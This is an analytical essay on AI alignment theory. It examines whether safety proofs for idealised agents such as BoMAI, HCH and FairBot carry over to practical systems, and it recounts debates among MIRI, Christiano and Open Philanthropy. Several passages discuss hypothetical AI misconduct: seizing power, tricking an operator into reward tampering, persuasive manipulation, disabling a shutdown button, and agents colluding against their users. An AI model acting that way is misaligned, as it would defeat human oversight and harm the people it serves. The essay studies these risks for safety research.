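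Every simplification hides something, so it helps to try several. In a footnote, Soares mentioned that others preferred to ask whether they could reduce alignment to making reliable predictions of human behaviour. Someone with a perfect predictor wouldn't need a formula for diamond, because they could ask what a chemist would say about each possible future. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, wanted to start with whatever training methods already worked, and look for either a way to make the resulting systems safe or a fundamental reason why it can't be done. Each starting point leaves different problems:

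| Assumption | A problem that remains |
|---|---|
| Unlimited computing power | how to find the diamond in a model when nobody knows its format |
| Reliable predictions of human behaviour | which questions to ask the predicted people, and when to trust their answers |
| Powerful AI comes from existing training methods | how to make it safe without making it much less capable |

Soares's footnote therefore weakens the case for assuming unlimited computing power in particular. He gave good reasons for simplifying, but they also apply to the other assumptions in the table. A problem that remains under several of these assumptions is a safer choice than a problem that appears under just one, because it is less likely to be a product of the assumption.

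### MIRI's later verdict

In 2022 a colleague at MIRI reported that Yudkowsky and Soares felt their past alignment research had failed. They didn't know of any new direction promising enough to concentrate on. The colleague later explained that the research had produced results, but too slowly to matter, given how soon they expected very capable AI. Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares had checked this explanation. Some people at MIRI were still working on the older problems.

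This counts against Soares's expectation, in his 2015 essay for MIRI, that the research would be useful "no matter how long it takes to create smarter-than-human machine intelligence". That can't be right if the machines arrive before the theory is finished. None of the three filters screens for whether researchers are likely to finish in time, and even a tractable problem, one that people can make progress on today, can take fifty years to solve.

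The verdict is weaker evidence that Soares's question leads researchers to worse problems than other methods do. MIRI had moved its main effort to more engineering-heavy research between 2017 and 2020, and Yudkowsky and Soares didn't find a direction they wanted to pursue there either. MIRI later made policy and communications its top priority. Someone who thinks there is more time than Yudkowsky and Soares did, or that AI can speed up the theory, could agree with them about the rate of progress and still choose problems as Soares did in 2015.

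### Cooperation between programs

Some new work still begins with unlimited computing power. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) collects open problems for mathematicians, sorted by field. Levine looks for mathematics that could make AI easier to understand, steer and cooperate with, and doesn't use Soares's question to choose the problems. But the first problem comes from an unbounded solution.

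It concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two FairBots might seem stuck, like Ann's and Bob's programs in the coin game, because each has to find out what the other will do.

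In fact they cooperate, and the reason is Löb's theorem. It states that if a suitable logical system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", then the system can prove the statement itself. The argument applies this to the statement "both FairBots cooperate":

1. If the statement has a proof, each FairBot will eventually find what it needs and cooperate, which makes the statement true.
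2. The logical system can prove step 1.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove the statement, so both FairBots find their proofs and cooperate.

The theorem that prevents an agent from trusting its successor's proofs is what allows these two programs to trust each other.

This FairBot may have to search through proofs of any length. Andrew Critch later described a version that stops at proofs of length *k*, and two copies of it cooperate if *k* is large enough. Levine's open problem is to find how large *k* must be. A good answer would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". The unbounded solution came first, a bounded version followed, and mathematicians now have an exact question about the proof length the bounded version needs.

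A simpler approach may work better in practice. A program can run its opponent's code and copy the result, except that one time in ten, at random, it skips the simulation and cooperates. Two such programs simulate each other in a chain that ends after ten programs on average, and they always cooperate. Supporters of this approach consider it more robust than searching for proofs. It also illustrates Sotala's point, since people who assume that a search can go on forever have less reason to look for a way to end it early.

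Both approaches assume that the programs can read each other's code, which even unlimited computing power would not guarantee. Levine also warns that AI agents able to read each other might work together against the people they are supposed to serve.

### What changes when AI can prove theorems

AI systems improved greatly at mathematics in 2026, and researchers already use them on problems like these. Levine, who wrote the survey with AI collaborators, describes work by Duclaux and colleagues in which an automated system writes proofs that pairs of programs will cooperate, and Lean, a proof-checking program, then verifies them.

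Soares would not have chosen theorem proving itself by asking his question, because people have long known how to find a proof with unlimited computing power, by generating every possible string of symbols and checking each one. The recent progress is therefore on the kind of problem he left to the rest of the field, though it still affects all three of his filters.

More problems are tractable once someone has stated them exactly, but stating them can be most of the work. Garrabrant began thinking about logical uncertainty in 2013. In 2014 he proposed a precise test for the statistical half of the problem, but he didn't find an algorithm that passed it until March 2015. An AI system might have found one much sooner. But he only had the idea of the gambler in February 2016, and he and Jessica Taylor proved the main result the same day, so a faster prover would have saved them very little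 time at that stage.

Exact problems are also more likely to become crowded, because anyone with a capable AI system can try them. Theorists who want to work on something that others will miss should look for problems that nobody has stated exactly.

The critical filter changes the most. Soares worried about relying on an untrustworthy machine, but people don't have to trust the machine that writes a proof if a reliable checker verifies every step. They can delegate the proof, but they still have to choose the statement carefully. Levine imagines an AI tool for proving inequalities that returns a correct proof of something weaker than the mathematician meant. Lean would also accept a correct proof about the ideal goodness of chess moves, though it would bring nobody closer to a program that plays chess.

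## What an unbounded version, once found, shows about the practical system

A proof about an agent's safety is more useful than a proof about ideal goodness, but it applies only to the agent it describes. If that agent needs unlimited computing power, someone still has to work out what the proof shows about a system that people can run. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) is a good test case. Its goal was an agent that, unlike AIXI, would gain nothing by seizing power.

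### An agent in a sealed room

BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence) is an agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The steps are grouped into episodes, and BoMAI tries to maximise only its reward for the current episode. The operator can open the door early, but that ends the episode, and the remaining steps give no reward. BoMAI therefore can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all the reward it was trying to get, so taking over the world would be useless to it.

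Cohen and colleagues also sketched a design for the room. The operator sits in a glass box inside two layers of concrete, with near-vacuums in between. If a sensor detects a leak, explosives destroy everything.

In some episodes a second person, the mentor, chooses BoMAI's actions. BoMAI is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn a lot from it. It has only a finite amount to learn, so the probability of handing over falls toward zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the long run BoMAI's expected reward is at least as high as the mentor's, and they think it would be far higher.

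The argument about the door has a gap, because BoMAI has to learn where its rewards come from. They might be the numbers the operator types or the numbers stored in the computer's memory, and both explanations fit everything BoMAI has seen as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. If BoMAI settled on the memory explanation, it might try to trick the operator into leaving the room and setting off something that changes the stored numbers.

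To close the gap, Cohen and colleagues make BoMAI prefer world-models that use little memory during an episode. Each extra unit of memory multiplies a model's weight by β, a number between 0 and 1. The memory explanation should need more units, because it has to compute what will happen outside before it can predict the reward. Suppose the memory explanation needs 130 units and the harmless one needs 100, but the memory explanation's program is simpler in other ways, so its starting weight is 1,000 times larger. If β is 0.9, the 30 extra units divide that weight by about 24, and the memory explanation still outweighs the harmless one. If β is 0.5, they divide it by about a billion, and BoMAI chooses the harmless explanation.

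A world-model is *benign* if its rewards don't depend on anything that the episode's actions cause outside the room. The theorem is that as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that BoMAI uses only benign models from some episode onward. It rests on these assumptions:

- The true world is among the possibilities that BoMAI considers, and so is the mentor's true way of choosing actions. BoMAI therefore has to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives, which is why nobody can run it.
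- Any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate one does.
- Nobody tampers with the computer, and no information leaves the room while the door is closed.

The proof is short. BoMAI's chosen model eventually becomes arbitrarily accurate. By the memory assumption, a model that accurate can be dangerous only if it uses more memory than the true one. But if β is small enough, BoMAI almost certainly stops choosing models that use more memory than the true one, so it stops choosing dangerous ones.

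The evidence for the memory assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues used a public leaderboard of programs that learn simple control tasks. For each task, they took the neural networks that scored above the median, measured the widest layer of each, and used the smallest of these widths as a stand-in for memory. The width was 64 for a lunar lander, whose state takes 8 numbers to describe, and 8 for a pendulum, whose state takes 3. But it was 20 for a car on a hill, whose state takes only 2. Programmers choose these widths and may choose larger ones than a task requires.

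The leaderboard also compares different tasks, while the assumption compares a model of the room with a model of the same room plus the world outside. Cohen and colleagues didn't claim to have settled the matter. A later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), still listed the more relevant comparison as a next step.

### What happens before the limit

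Cohen posted an early version online in 2019 and offered prizes for comments. Paul Christiano, who won several, argued that if a method becomes safe only when it is also hopelessly uncompetitive, its behavior in the limit is a poor guide to its behavior before that. BoMAI considers every possible sequence of actions, and an episode with just 100 yes-or-no choices has about 10³⁰ of them. Christiano doubted that the result would be smarter than a group of 10³⁰ people, who could carry out the same search or think of something better.

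Cohen agreed that researchers should analyse safety and competitiveness together, but didn't think BoMAI's safety came from being uncompetitive. A practical version would replace the exhaustive search with a faster one that samples promising branches. Cohen accepted that researchers would then have to check whether the replacement had broken the safety result, for example by letting part of the system pursue a goal of its own.

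Christiano also found a flaw in the early version, which favored world-models that ran quickly but did not count the time needed to construct them. A model could contain a table of ready-made predictions for the first *N* episodes. The table would add almost nothing to the length of the model's description, and looking up a prediction would take hardly any time. Christiano estimated that the preference for speed would have no useful effect until *N* exceeded the longest time that a program of about a trillion bits can run before stopping, which is more episodes than any real agent would reach.

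Cohen conceded the point, and the published paper uses the preference for low memory instead. The flaw did not affect the theorem, which is about the limit and so does not depend on what happens in any finite number of episodes. A correct theorem about the limit can therefore describe an agent whose safety feature does nothing during the lifetime of the universe. But Christiano could find the flaw only because Cohen had specified the agent exactly, which is a good reason to ask people for exact specifications.

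Christiano also complained that the theorem is weaker than the intuition behind it. Suppose BoMAI acts on a wrong belief about its memory. Its prediction fails, the wrong model loses weight, and after enough failures BoMAI stops using it. An agent could cause a thousand disasters, behave well from then on, and still satisfy the theorem. Christiano argued that safety in the limit is fairly easy to get if nothing can go irreversibly wrong along the way.

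Cohen answered that the proof doesn't rely on this kind of trial and error. The preference for models that need fewer computational resources is meant to make BoMAI reject dangerous models without ever acting on them. That is a fair defence of the design, but the theorem still allows any finite number of dangerous episodes.

The published paper makes only "informal claims" about the period before the limit. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to learn early, partly from the mentor, that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This is plausible, but a smaller β could delay that learning. Suppose a crude model of the world uses 40 units of memory and the true one uses 100. The true model needs about 9 bits of evidence to catch up if β is 0.9 (each bit doubles its odds), but 60 bits if β is 0.5. A smaller β may therefore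 leave BoMAI relying on a poor model for longer, even though it gives a stronger guarantee in the end.

Even an agent that has reached the limit can do harm. Cohen originally called BoMAI "benign" but changed the title to "unambitious" because the proof established only that. BoMAI still gets more reward for a convincing answer than for a correct but unconvincing one. Wei Dai, another commenter, worried that it might convince the operator of a persuasive but terrible idea, which the operator would then spread. Cohen thought this unlikely to end in catastrophe, since BoMAI would have no reason to aim for one.

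### A tree of people

Christiano proposed an ideal of his own in 2016. A man called Hugh answers a question with the help of a machine that answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. Hugh therefore consults copies of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. Christiano named this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".

Suppose Hugh has to judge the design of a bridge. He might split the problem into ten questions, about the steel, the wind and so on, and give each to a copy of himself, who has a day to think and can split that question into ten more. With ten levels, counting Hugh's own, this takes about 1.1 billion people and three million years of work. HCH defines everything exactly except Hugh, so turning it into a program would also require a perfect simulation of a person.

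Christiano hoped that a practical version would reflect Hugh's considered judgment. He saw a tension, though, because a more guarded Hugh is more likely to protect his own interests but gets less done. One way to build the practical version is to train a model to predict what a person would say after consulting the model itself. Another is to train it to predict the final answer of the whole ideal tree. Christiano expected the first to predict less well but be easier to build.

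Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub (2021), in *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, suggested HCH as one possible target for training. ("Prosaic" means using the existing kind of machine learning.) His plan begins like this:

1. Define a simple class of agents that can do powerful things but never have a reason to deceive anyone. His best guess was agents that care only about their next action.
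2. Find a way to check whether a model that isn't yet deceptive belongs to this class.
3. Use the check early in training to get a model of the right kind, then continue training in a way that keeps it in the class.

Hubinger guessed that the check would be the hardest part. Yudkowsky thought the plan was in trouble as soon as it called for a short-sighted agent that could do something important. Designing microscopic machines that work for hours or days, for example, requires reasoning about distant consequences. Hubinger answered that his agent could do that reasoning to work out what HCH would say, and that its only goal would be to give the same answer.

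Another commenter, Edouard Harris, restated the plan using the example of a trustworthy man called Bob. If researchers could run a perfect copy of Bob a million times faster, the copy could think about alignment for a million years in one year. They can't, so they train a model on Bob's behaviour instead. Harris took Yudkowsky's objection to be that nobody could find a Bob trustworthy enough.

Yudkowsky replied that a faithful copy of Bob would arrive many years too late. He said the imitations available sooner would be imperfect and would, "if they scale to do vast amounts of work, kill you". He agreed that extremely complicated uses would eventually break even a perfectly simulated Bob, but thought schemes like HCH would fail long before then.

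Hubinger accepted this as an objection to plain imitation, since a model that behaves like Bob during training may have different goals that happen to produce the same behaviour. But he thought the ideal, in which the real Bob is multiplied, was "very likely to be safe and superhuman", though probably not fully competitive. He wanted a model that was actually trying to imitate this ideal. The argument was mostly about whether anyone could get such a model, so a proof that HCH is safe would not have settled it.

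In the same discussion, John Wentworth argued that an AI that imitates people working on alignment is at least as safe as those people if it does the kind of work they would do and imitates them correctly. Even an ideal HCH may not meet the first condition, since no real research group consists of a billion copies of one person who each work for a day. In practice, training may also fail to produce a correct imitation.

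### What must be added

To carry safety over from an ideal to an approximation, researchers need an error bound, a reason to think the errors aren't adversarial, and a claim about how the system behaves before it reaches the limit.

An error bound limits how far off the approximation can be. Suppose a system estimates the value of every plan to within ε and picks the plan with the highest estimate. It may underestimate the best plan by up to ε and overestimate the chosen plan by up to ε, so the chosen plan is at most 2ε worse than the best. If ε is 1 and the best plan is worth 10, the system will never choose a plan worth less than 8.

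This works only if the bound covers every plan, but tests of a trained network usually measure an average. A good average can hide rare, large overestimates like those that misled the diamond machine's search. AIXI is also optimal only on average. No agent has a higher expected reward across all the worlds AIXI considers, weighted by simplicity, but as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, AIXI doesn't earn the most reward possible in every world. Its optimality on average guarantees little about the world people live in.

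Errors are adversarial if something steers the system toward the harmful ones, as a search for the best plan does. Without a bound on every plan, researchers need another reason to believe this won't happen. Suppose each imitation of Hugh answers wrongly 1% of the time. Out of 1.1 billion answers, 11 million would be wrong, which would be a problem even if the mistakes were random. Asking several copies and taking the majority answer may not help, because copies of one trained model can all make the same mistake. If the wrong answer is persuasive, the next copy will pass it up the tree.

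Behaviour before the limit matters because every real system operates there, and a theorem about the limit does not rule out that this behaviour is safer or more dangerous than behaviour at the limit. The planner that was safe at depth 4 and tampered at depth 5 shows that the limit can be worse than the approximation. BoMAI's dangerous early episodes would be a case where the approximation is worse than the limit.

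Cohen and colleagues compare BoMAI with minimax, the full search in chess, and argue that without minimax nobody could have conceived of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself. This is a good reason to look for the ideal first. But chess programmers never needed any guarantee from minimax to carry over to their programs. Opponents deliberately looked for positions that the programs misjudged, and the programmers fixed what they could and played again, which was acceptable because a lost game did no harm.

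### Agents that are part of their world

BoMAI's proof assumes that nobody tampers with its computer, so BoMAI, like AIXI, is partly separate from the world it acts in. Researchers have since made progress on ideal agents without that separation. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies the most direct repair, having AIXI predict its own actions along with everything else. In one example, the world returns whatever bit the agent has just output, and for some sequences of actions the agent never reliably learns even this rule.

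An adversary has to choose those actions, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would ever choose them itself. They also show that rescaling the agent's probabilities to always add up to 1 lets it learn any deterministic world. Two ideals that look almost identical can therefore have different guarantees, and an engineer who approximates one of them would need to know which one.

A more thorough repair uses a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult the device. It can answer at random where a definite answer would cause a contradiction. If Ann's and Bob's programs consult it in their coin game, the only consistent outcome is that each coin comes up heads half the time. With this device, an agent like AIXI can include itself among its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach, partly because some reflective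 oracles are limit computable. Their main reservation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would approach self-improvement.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to define agents that predict a universe that includes them. The agents' predictions converge on the truth if the true universe is among their hypotheses, an assumption much like the one BoMAI's proof requires. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself, such an agent can cooperate, because its own choice is evidence about what the copy will do.

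*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) comes closer to the kind of bound an approximation would need. Suppose every second bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, and the remaining bits follow no pattern that a program could compute. Ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn the repetition, but Kusum's predictor learns it. If describing the rule takes 100 bits, including some fixed overhead, the predictor's total disadvantage compared with the rule cannot exceed 100 bits. Each time the predictor gives the correct repeated bit a probability of 50% or less, it adds at least one bit to this disadvantage, so this can happen at most 100 times.

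The bound holds for a sequence of any length, not only in the limit. But it doesn't fix when the mistakes happen, so the hundredth could come after a million correct predictions. It also applies only to an ideal predictor, and anyone who builds an approximation would have to prove a separate bound for it.

Wyeth (2025) had difficulty with a step of this kind in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*. The agents it studies predict their own later actions instead of planning them. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) compares this to human planning, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following. Wyeth tried to prove that such an agent's choices are nearly optimal if it is nearly certain that it will keep choosing actions in the same way.

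One of Wyeth's examples shows why an agent's doubt about its own later actions matters. An agent on an island wants to reach another island and swims well, but once in the water it could choose to sink. Suppose arriving is worth 1, staying put 0 and drowning −100. An agent that is 98% sure it would swim expects −1.02 from jumping in, so it stays put and never finds out that it would have swum.

An agent with less than about 1% doubt would jump. Requiring the doubt to be very small may still not be enough, because an agent can predict its usual actions almost perfectly and be wrong about what it would do after an action it never takes. Wyeth later marked the theorem as broken because the agent may underestimate the value of such actions, and doubted that it was true as stated.

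Wyeth also warns that a theory of unbounded agents inside a bounded universe could be a "theory of nothing". Real agents are smaller than the world around them, and the result of giving both the agent and the world more computing power may depend on which grows faster. If so, a practical system has several possible ideals, and its designers would have to say which one they mean it to approximate.

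### Which readings claimed that an ideal was enough?

Meeting the demand is not sufficient for safety under any of the three readings. On the deployment reading, an unbounded solution is necessary for trust, but Soares and Fallenstein also wanted to know exactly why the practical system should solve the problem, and an error bound would be part of the answer. On the clarity reading, BoMAI shows that its designers can state a solution to the problem they chose, but not that they chose the right problem. The selection reading is only about what to work on.

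Yudkowsky's objection to imperfect Bobs therefore counts against a plan for building AI, not against the demand for an unbounded solution. But supporters of the demand can't use BoMAI's theorem as evidence that a real agent in a real sealed room would be safe unless they also show that the agent's approximations preserve the result and that the agent would be safe from its first episode.

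## How supporters and critics answered different claims, 2013 to 2022

People outside MIRI often had to guess which of the three readings they were arguing against. Several of these arguments are on record, and in most of them one side rejected a claim the other wasn't making.

### The conversation of 2013

In October 2013 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, met Yudkowsky and MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, to find out what MIRI was doing and why. Two scientists who shared some of Karnofsky's doubts, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei (later a co-founder of Anthropic), joined them. MIRI (2014) published the transcript.

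Amodei suggested that an AI could explain its plans and get people's feedback on each step, so that nobody would have to write down human values in advance. Yudkowsky replied that he distrusted anyone who hoped to avoid the basic problem this way. He compared the approach to building a theorem-prover without understanding how an ideal one would work "given infinite computing power". His objection fits the clarity reading, but it rests partly on the deployment reading, since he also wanted to make "strong statements about the AI not manipulating the humans".

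Karnofsky agreed that people would have to solve these problems. He thought they would have much better tools after more progress in AI, and that the right place to work was "the laboratory where you're able to poke your AI". This is an objection to choosing the problems in 2013, and Yudkowsky's point about theorem-provers doesn't answer it. Steinhardt noticed the mismatch. As he understood it, Yudkowsky was asking people only to say concretely how the people in the loop would correct the AI, not to settle ethics at once. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that he could then point out how it would kill them.

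Karnofsky's forecast has partly come true, since AI systems now write proofs for this kind of research.

The group also argued about different claims when discussing testing. Yudkowsky described an AI that had made people happy 10,000 times, always by making them smile. Once it became powerful enough to cover everything with smiley faces, it did that instead. Steinhardt and Amodei objected that an AI with such a crude model of the world would fail at ordinary tasks long before it became dangerous. But Yudkowsky's AI could tell happiness from a smiley face. Its programmers had misunderstood its goal, because the 10,000 successes were equally consistent with pursuing happiness and pursuing smiles. Steinhardt and Amodei's objection was about incompetent machines, so it didn't address the testing premise Yudkowsky was defending.

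The longest misunderstanding was about the obstacle that Löb's theorem poses to an agent trusting its successor's proofs. Steinhardt suggested that MIRI worked on this because any solution to the alignment problem would probably have to overcome it. Yudkowsky said this wasn't the reason. He valued the problem because it was precise enough for other people to start working on, and he thought it might never come up in the eventual theory of AI.

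Steinhardt had heard him say several times that it wasn't a big obstacle, and each time took this to mean a small obstacle rather than possibly none. So a well-informed listener had heard a requirement for safe AI (the deployment reading) when the speaker meant a good place to begin (the selection reading).

Near the end, Steinhardt proposed a problem that also assumed unlimited computing power. An AI with that power, and even a device that solves the halting problem, must find out which goal it is supposed to adopt. Steinhardt had heard the problem from Paul Christiano and found it much more exciting than the one about Löb's theorem. So he objected to one of the problems MIRI had chosen, not to simplifying a problem in this way.

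Yudkowsky gave the example of an agent that has no reason to disable its own shutdown button. Steinhardt's first version was a program that reads an input every thousand instructions and stops if the input is 1, which almost any program can be adapted to do. Yudkowsky answered that this describes the machine the agent runs on, not the agent, which would build another machine without the button as soon as it could. They eventually agreed on the method of looking for smaller problems that can be stated exactly and that the full problem depends on.

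### What the reviewers of 2016 were asked to judge

Three years later Karnofsky was running the Open Philanthropy Project, which had to decide how much money to give MIRI. Open Philanthropy asked for MIRI's best recent results and received five, all in agent foundations. Seven computer science professors, a graduate student and four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers (Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and Christopher Olah) reviewed the written papers. The fifth result, logical induction, was still confidential, so only Christiano and a programme officer, Daniel Dewey, reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research would make AI safer.

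Open Philanthropy published anonymous reviews of three papers. *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* each solved half of the problem of logical uncertainty. In the third, *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar got an existing theorem-proving program to reason, within limits, about its own proofs.

Before the reviews began, Soares forecast how the external reviewers would judge each paper:

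| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | What external reviewers wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | one was "not extremely impressed"; another liked the general area but not the particular problems |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | one found gaps in the main proof; another thought it added very little to existing knowledge |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% | 65% | 10% | the only reviewer found it technically impressive, but hard to judge in practice |

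He was roughly right about the first two papers and too pessimistic about the third. He had also written that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result in *Asymptotic Convergence* incorrect. One reviewer wrote that its validity "cannot be established" from the proof as it stood, but suspected that the proof could be fixed. Soares accepted that the proof was "a bit lax", and his co-author Jessica Taylor posted clarifications.

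Open Philanthropy summed up the work as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the paper on HOL as a notable exception. It compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Its advisers generally didn't think solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks of AI, and they strongly agreed that the solutions were especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy called its judgement about the research's relevance "particularly tentative". Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers.

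MIRI received $500,000. Open Philanthropy had considered giving it $1.5 million a year for two years.

The verdict on quality is harder to interpret because MIRI had predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without long discussions, whether or not it had made real progress. If good work of this kind gets a lukewarm review 80% of the time and poor work gets one 95% of the time, someone who starts with a 50% chance that the work is good should lower it only to about 46% after a lukewarm review. Such a review would be weak evidence against MIRI's work, but it would also give donors very little help in judging it.

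A commenter on Soares's *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case* (2016) found it hard to believe that even experts needed so much explanation, particularly since several people involved in the review had worked with MIRI before. The commenter bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next evaluation of MIRI's research would be no more favourable, and lost. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), the next grant was $3.75 million over three years.

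### Four objections and Soares's replies

One of the advisers doubted that the paper on HOL addressed a real problem, because real agents would be "heuristic reasoners" that use logic when it helps rather than proving theorems about everything. That would be a serious objection to a blueprint, but Soares wrote that building practical AI out of such theorem-provers was "in no way the goal". He replied to the adviser that if heuristics approximate something that wouldn't work, the approximation "probably won't work too well either".

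Soares was right that heuristics don't remove the difficulties of self-reference. In Ann and Bob's coin game, a program that can simulate its opponent wins whether the opponent proves theorems or follows rules of thumb. But his answer fails as a general principle, because the depth-4 planner does its job even though the unlimited search it approximates would tamper. He needed to show that the particular fault he was studying is still present in the approximation. He did grant that there were plenty of good reasons to think the problem could wait.

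The complaint that MIRI's algorithms were exponentially slow is the clearest case of a critic judging theoretical work as if it were a practical design. The reviewer expected the search through all proofs to blow up "before we see any reasonable probabilities", and it certainly would, since an alphabet of 50 symbols already gives about 10³⁴ strings of 20 symbols to check. Soares described the plan as beginning with ideals like Solomonoff induction "and working inwards". That answers the complaint, although a funder could still ask how much progress anyone had made from those ideals toward practical methods.

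Another adviser made the better objection that eventual perfection isn't the same as safety. *Inductive Coherence* requires a program's probabilities to become consistent in the long run. Suppose a program gives 50% to every statement it can't prove or disprove. When exactly one of three such statements is true, its probabilities add up to 1.5 rather than 1, so it fails the requirement. It might still be safe, because it is never sure of anything it hasn't proved. Another program could pass even if it were certain of falsehoods for its first million days, as long as it corrected itself afterwards.

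Christiano later found the same weakness in the theorem about the agent in the sealed room. Soares agreed that the perfect can be the enemy of the good, and said he was using simple mathematical models to fill "the most basic gaps in our understanding of good reasoning". The adviser had asked whether the property makes a system safe. Soares answered that studying it makes people less confused, which could be true even if the property doesn't make a system safe.

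The same adviser thought long-run behaviour was the wrong thing to study, and wanted to know whether "a fixed system is behaving reasonably or not". The example was Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action and then picks the action with the highest estimate. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. At least one estimate is too high three times out of four, so the highest estimate averages 0.5 instead of 0. *Double Q-learning* keeps two separate sets of estimates. It chooses an action using one set and takes that action's value from the other, which brings the average back to 0 in this example.

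That is an exact diagnosis of a fault in a system people actually use, and it required no theory of ideal reasoning. The fault is closely related to the one in the diamond machine, whose search picked plans its network overestimated. Soares agreed that this was a good kind of research, but he expected the machine learning community to do it anyway, so he thought MIRI could add more by working on something else. This is the selection reading, specifically its filter for uncrowded problems.

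### What Soares also asserted

In reply to another comment, Soares came closer to the position that the critics had attacked than these replies suggest. He said that MIRI's researchers looked for obstacles that they couldn't overcome even with a Jupiter-sized computer, and mostly didn't choose problems by working backward from imagined disasters. They used mathematical intuition to decide which obstacle to work on. He found this very hard to pass on, and hoped that a record of solved and unsolved problems would let other people judge those intuitions.

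But in the same document he called reliable abstract reasoning "a crucial part of AI alignment" and doubted that humanity could achieve it without a principled understanding of how the system reasons, which he also called "fairly indispensable." So the critics hadn't invented the deployment reading, which appeared a few pages away from the replies that seemed to disown it.

One adviser came close to stating Soares's view correctly, suggesting that MIRI simply thought more theoretically principled methods were "likely to be more safe" than less principled ones. Soares replied that his main reasons were more like that. This claim is only a comparison, which is much easier to defend than a requirement. It leaves open how much safer the principled methods would be, and what would have to be given up to use them.

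### Taylor's account

Jessica Taylor of MIRI made the next attempt to explain the research. According to MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017), she had written up the key motivations for agent foundations, following a post on why MIRI's researchers and Christiano were pursuing different directions. Taylor distinguishes reasoning that a system's designers understand from reasoning inside parts they don't. In AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, the designers understand the tree search and the training through self-play, but not how the neural network judges a move.

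In outline, Taylor's argument is:

1. The first AI systems powerful enough to change the world's situation decisively will be good at planning, which means predicting the consequences of different actions and choosing among them.
2. If AI develops in the ordinary way, this planning will happen inside parts that nobody understands.
3. Planning that arises there will come with a more or less random goal.
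4. Those systems will therefore pursue goals that conflict with people's, and the result will be a catastrophe.

This argument supports the deployment reading better than a general appeal to understanding does, because it explains what goes wrong inside a system that nobody understands. But none of its steps involves an unlimited computer. Taylor mentions large amounts of computing power only to illustrate how the dangerous parts might take over. Suppose a programmer uses trial and error with selection to breed programs that play video games. With enough computation, these programs may plan far better than the selection process, so most of the system's intelligence ends up where the programmer can't see it.

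The argument also allows several responses. People could use only limited AI systems and do the planning themselves, or hope that ordinary methods will keep the planning in parts they understand. Christiano aimed to make systems safe even if their planning happened in opaque parts. MIRI wanted to find the principles of good planning and build AI on them. Taylor admitted that nobody had yet given a clean argument that topics like decision theory were the right way to look for those principles.

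Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose conversation with Taylor led to the account, was most sceptical of the first step. He thought that the first decisive systems might be limited in a similar way to AlphaGo, which considers the consequences of moves on a board but has no concept of consequences in the physical world. Soares said that he would be less worried if nobody could build a highly capable AI without understanding good planning. He expected that people could build one without that understanding, and that it would be much harder to align. The arrival of capable systems that nobody fully understands therefore fits his prediction.

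### Dewey's credences

Dewey published his own assessment later in 2017. After more than 100 hours of work on more detailed versions of MIRI's case, he settled for a simple one. In that version, people will make many mistakes in designing an AI if they don't have a satisfying description of how it should reason and make decisions, and even minor mistakes could be catastrophic.

Dewey found AIXI and similar ideals unsatisfying for most of the reasons that MIRI did. He also thought people should be very worried about an advanced AI unless they had a description of what it was doing that made them confident in it, which is a version of the explanation premise. But he rejected the idea that the description had to come from agent foundations. He thought it more promising to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

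Dewey gave a tentative 25% to the possibility that agent foundations would apply to early advanced AI at all. He couldn't find a single case in which someone had used a complete mathematical description of this kind to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. He also counted it against the research that it had few strong supporters among AI researchers. This left two estimates of the chance that it would significantly help people build aligned AI if it reached a high level of maturity:

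| Situation | Dewey's credence |
|---|---|
| people do relatively little other alignment research | about 20% |
| people do a reasonable amount of other alignment research | about 10% |

Both numbers are conditional on the research succeeding on its own terms. If it had a 50% chance of success, the 10% would fall to 5%. Dewey still wanted somebody to fund the research because few others would, and he thought MIRI was about the right size for the purpose.

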